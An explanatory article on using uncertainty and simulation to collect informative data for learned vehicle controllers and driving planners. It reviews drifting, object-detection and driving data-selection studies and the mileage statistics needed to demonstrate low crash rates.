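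Engineers can sometimes collect the data they need about a dangerous situation without recreating the danger. Tyres behave the same under hard braking whether or not there is an obstacle ahead, so a car can record hard stops on an empty track. A model that separates the car's motion from the obstacle's position can then use those recordings to predict what would happen in a real emergency. This does not work if the manoeuvre is itself dangerous, such as a swerve that might roll the car over.

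If a region remains unreachable, the usual response is to leave the model uncertain there and keep the controller away. This is sensible for a robot arm that never needs to enter the region, but another driver can force a car into a situation that its own exploration would never have allowed. A controller can therefore satisfy every constraint during learning and still have no relevant data when an emergency begins.

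### Simulation as a substitute

A crash in a simulator harms nobody, so engineers can start runs in any state and explore without constraints. Castañeda and colleagues used this to adapt a method designed for safe exploration on a running system. In each round, they picked the most uncertain states and actions in a ring just outside the region already judged stable, simulated short runs from them, and extended the region as far as the stability condition held. For a pendulum with twice the mass that the initial model assumed, 425 data points were enough for a controller that performed almost as well as one with the true dynamics. They checked the condition only at sampled states, so the method does not rigorously guarantee stability throughout the final region.

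In that experiment, the simulator contained the true dynamics. Yang and colleagues accept that a sufficiently accurate simulator removes the need for safe exploration, but note that such simulators are rare in robotics and driving. If the simulated brakes always deliver 8 m/s², no score for selecting runs can uncover that a damp road allows only 6.

A more realistic use of a simulator is to provide the safe start. Wendl and colleagues treat the real dynamics as the simulator's prediction plus an error of limited size, and require the cautious policy to be safe for every error within that limit. If the engineer allows for a braking error of 1 m/s², the car plans for 7 m/s² and a stopping distance of 64 metres from 30 m/s. On the damp road it needs 75 metres, so the limit is too small. With an allowance of 2 m/s², the car would stop in time, but it would also brake earlier on every dry road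 until real data narrowed the range.

To test this kind of transfer, As and colleagues trained ActSafe for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment and then changed the strength of the motors or the damping of the floor. Without pessimism and the optimiser that enforced the constraints, the robot sometimes exceeded its cost budget after the change. Pessimism sometimes reduced its reward. The second environment was also a simulation, and the researchers chose how much it differed from the first. Engineers working with a real machine have to estimate how much it differs from the simulator using recordings, and they have the fewest recordings of the dangerous situations they wanted the simulator for.

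## Evidence from real vehicles and recorded driving

A test track lets engineers collect data near the limits of a real car without other traffic. Davydov, Djeumou and colleagues (2024), in *First, Learn What You Don't Know*, used model uncertainty to choose manoeuvres that would reveal how a Toyota Supra's tyres behave near the limit of grip. They then tested whether the car could drift, or hold a controlled slide through a turn. A controller that can drift might steer around an obstacle when an ordinary one would let the car spin.

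### A tyre model that adapts in seconds

The model adds a learned correction to textbook equations of motion:

xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ, uₜ) + θᵀφ(zₜ) + noise.

Here h models the car as having one front and one rear wheel. The input z contains the speed, the rate of turning (yaw rate), the sideways slip, the rear wheel speed, the steering angle and the engine torque. For each predicted quantity, a neural network turns z into 16 features φ, and θ holds their weights. Davydov and colleagues trained the network on about 19 minutes of earlier drifting, including failed attempts. They chose features that would let the model adapt to new conditions within about a second by updating θ alone.

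Because the correction is linear in θ, the planner can score a run the same way as in Bayesian linear regression, by adding up the information gain ½ ln(1 + v/σ²) at each step. It then subtracts penalties for leaving a reference path and for abrupt control. Davydov and colleagues found that correcting the sum for overlap between steps barely changed the planned runs. The planner also keeps the predicted path on the track, but it does not account for errors in that prediction.

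### Nine seconds of informative driving

The car made three runs of 4.5 seconds each. In the first, the planner had no reward for information, and the car accelerated in a straight line. The planner chose the second run to gain information, and the car used more torque and steered to both sides. After an update, the planner chose a third run in which the car turned even faster.

Davydov and colleagues then had the car drift around a figure of eight, with three attempts per model and no learning during the attempts. They ran all these tests on the real car and used the model only for planning and control. In the table, uncertainty is the size of the covariance matrix of θ before scaling by the noise. The sideways error covers only the part of each attempt before a spin or a human takeover.

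| Data for the update | Yaw-rate uncertainty | Total uncertainty | Median sideways error | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 | 33.98 | – | – |
| One straight run | 1.43 | 3.79 | 3.19 m | 0 of 3 |
| One informative run | 0.81 | 3.24 | 1.31 m | 0 of 3 |
| Two informative runs | 0.49 | 1.71 | 0.83 m | 3 of 3 |

The straight run removed almost as much total uncertainty as the first informative run, but it removed less of the uncertainty about turning, and that uncertainty probably mattered more for drifting.

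The successful model had twice as much new data as the others, so targeting alone does not explain its success. When the runs were equally long, the model trained with the informative run had a smaller sideways error than the one trained with the straight run, but neither finished the course. Driving straight is a weak baseline for learning how a car turns. Random steering or a slalom planned by an engineer might have worked as well as the information score, but Davydov and colleagues tested neither.

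A second experiment shows why it helps to collect data before the manoeuvre. A model that learned only while driving needed more than 150 metres to settle into a drift, even in the better of its two attempts. The model with data from two informative runs started its drift cleanly. The car in the earlier braking example had only 56 metres to stop, so learning during the emergency would have come too late.

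The informative runs were not drifts, so milder manoeuvres can improve predictions of more extreme ones. But the network had already learned from 19 minutes of drifting. The nine seconds of new data adjusted that network and could not have replaced the riskier recordings it first learned from.

### Choosing images for a perception system

A company can also use uncertainty to choose among recordings it already has. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system NVIDIA built to select which images people should label. The system scores each image by how much several object-detection networks disagree. If two networks give probabilities of 10% and 90% that a patch contains a pedestrian, the score is 0.37. If both give 50%, the score is zero because their predictions match, even though both are uncertain.

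The main test was to improve detection of people and bicycles at night. The system chose 19,000 images from a pool of two million, and human experts chose another 19,000. The system's images improved detection precision for bicycles by 5.9%, compared with 1.4% for the experts' images. But the test set contained images from both selections. On test images that only the experts had chosen, the bicycle gains were 3.2% with the system's images and 2.3% with the experts', and the two methods were almost equal for people.

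Haussmann and colleagues compared the score with random selection in a separate experiment. They started with 100,000 images and added 200,000. Precision reached 70.9 when they added the most uncertain images and 67.7 when they added random ones. After three such rounds, when both methods had used most of the pool, precision was 69.5 with uncertain images and 69.2 with random ones. These experiments measured perception, and a better detector does not necessarily make a car drive more safely.

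### Training on scenes that planners find difficult

Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at Waymo (2022) tested driving itself, though only in simulation. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, they trained a model to predict how likely Waymo's development planners were to have a collision or near-miss when driving a recorded scene in simulation. To train a different planner, they used this difficulty score to select ten-second segments from more than 14,000 hours of driving.

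The table shows results on 20,000 randomly chosen test segments, averaged over ten training runs. For the last row, training began with an ordinary mix of segments and gradually shifted toward difficult ones.

| Training data | Collisions | Any failure | Progress along route |
|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
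| Most difficult tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Gradual shift, same amount | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

The study provides strong evidence by the standards of the field because it had a random control, repeated training and a test set chosen without using the score. A random tenth of the data worked as well as all of it, so the ordinary driving data was highly redundant. Training only on the most difficult segments reduced collisions but made the planner worse at following the route and staying on the road in easy scenes.

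A collision rate of 1.25% per ten-second segment means about one collision every 13 minutes. The planner was far from ready for real roads, and a method that helps it may help a mature system less. Bronstein and colleagues also suggest using the score to find places where a fleet should collect new data, but they tested it only on existing recordings.

### Newer studies that report collisions

Three later studies compared their selection rules with random selection and reported a measure of collisions:

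- Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, favour clips in which the surroundings change a lot, as a sign of difficulty.
- Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, use small training runs to estimate how much clips from each city improve driving. They then repeatedly add a clip from the city with the largest expected gain.
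- Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PAD*, use an influence score to choose synthetic demonstrations.

None of these scores directly measures uncertainty or rarity. All three studies tested driving plans, mostly short paths planned from recorded scenes, rather than cars on the road. The table compares each method with random selection at the same budget.

| Study and budget | Collision measure | Random | Targeted |
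|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, 30% of clips | Collision rate, lower is better | 0.37% | 0.21% |
| Dimlioglu and colleagues, 4,000 ordinary clips | Avoidance score, higher is better | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| Dimlioglu and colleagues, 1,600 preselected clips | Avoidance score, higher is better | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, 25% of synthetic pool | Avoidance score, higher is better | 98.1 | 98.3 |

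The gap in the first result corresponds to only about ten of the roughly 6,000 labelled frames in the test set. Jiang and colleagues also took the random result from an earlier paper. Their tests suggest that most of the gain came from a simpler step, balancing the first batch by weather, light and the car's motion. With that step alone, the collision rate was 0.23%. Adding the scene-change score raised it to 0.31%, and keeping only frames with other road users nearby reduced it to 0.21%.

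Dimlioglu and colleagues found larger gains in the overall driving score, which combines collisions with staying on the road, progress, comfort and other measures. With 4,000 ordinary clips, the score was 84.3 for their method and 80.4 for random selection. Their method matched the random result with about 18% as many clips. But it reduces only the training data, not the labelling, because it ranks clips by the planner's driving score on each, which requires detailed labels for the whole pool. They also used a single random ordering of the pool, so the reported spread between training runs doesn't show how much the random result would vary with a different selection of clips.

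In the same study, one baseline measured uncertainty as the entropy of the planner's probabilities for different paths and chose the clips with the highest values. After adding 2,000 of these clips, the planner scored 69.9, below the 72.0 it scored without any new data. Random selection reached 78.4, and a rule that chose varied clips reached 81.4. Entropy can be high because several paths are equally good, and the clips with the highest entropy may also resemble one another. In the UAIL driving simulator, however, selecting recordings by uncertainty had beaten random selection, so the result depends on how engineers measure uncertainty and what the pool contains.

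Xu and colleagues raised the overall score from 85.7 with random selection to 88.3, but collision avoidance barely changed. Much of the gain came from the comfort score, which rose from 79.0 to 87.9. On a harder benchmark, the overall score rose from 29.2 to 32.9, but collision avoidance fell slightly, from 83.8 to 83.3, in the second stage, which tests the planner away from the recorded path.

Their formula may neglect the scenes where the planner most needs help. It estimates how much each demonstration would help the planner imitate the recorded driver in a set of calibration scenes, then multiplies each estimate by

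Aⱼ = (score in scene j − average score) / standard deviation.

If the planner does badly in a scene, Aⱼ is negative, so a demonstration that would help it copy the recorded driver there gets a lower score. *CUPID* applies negative weights to the robot's own actions in failed runs, whereas here they apply to the recorded driver's path, which is often what the planner should learn.

### Why fleet results are hard to read

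No public study appears to have isolated the effect of targeted collection on the safety of deployed vehicles. If a company's crash rate falls after it changes how it selects data, the cause could also be a new model, better sensors, more training or easier roads.

Recent technical reports show the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Apollo World* (2026) describes training on about 1.2 billion frames, with interactions and rare behaviour oversampled. The collision rate in an offline test fell from 1.51% to 0.60% after a stage of reinforcement learning, but this compares training stages, not sampling methods. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a simulated driving challenge, combined rarity, similarity to past failures and scene descriptions to select 1,400 clips. Its developers also corrected the map labels on those clips, so the effect of the selection cannot be isolated from the entry's driving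 score.

*Improving While Deployed* (2026) shows that a controlled comparison is possible. It describes a test of several ways to learn from human takeovers, using 596 simulated scenarios that come from real takeovers. Every method had the same starting model, takeover data and training budget, so the test doesn't measure the effect of choosing different data.

Outside researchers can seldom fill the gap, because NVIDIA's night images and Waymo's 14,000 hours of driving are internal data. Waymo's public *WOD-E2E* dataset contains only scenes that hand-written rules and AI models helped select, such as roadworks, cut-ins and debris, so researchers cannot use it to test how well a score finds rare events in ordinary driving.

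### How many miles a low failure rate requires

Even with full access to a fleet, serious failures are too rare for quick conclusions. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile. The probability of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, this probability must be at most 0.05, so

m ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

Showing that a car has fewer than two crashes per million miles takes 1.5 million miles without a crash. Showing that it has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take six years to cover that distance. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles. A major software update could also make the earlier miles poor evidence about the new version.

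Comparing two collection rules takes even more driving. Suppose random collection leads to N crashes on average and targeted collection reduces them by 15%, roughly the reduction in Waymo's simulations. The expected difference is 0.15N, with a standard deviation of √(1.85N). An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level requires it to be about 2.8 standard deviations, which gives N ≈ 645. At four crashes per million miles, each version of the car would have to drive about 160 million miles.

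Companies can shorten the test by counting events that happen more often, such as hard braking. At the local-road rate of 0.02 hard brakings per mile, detecting a 15% change would take only about 32,000 miles per version. But a controller can brake hard less often because it anticipates danger better or because it fails to brake when it should.
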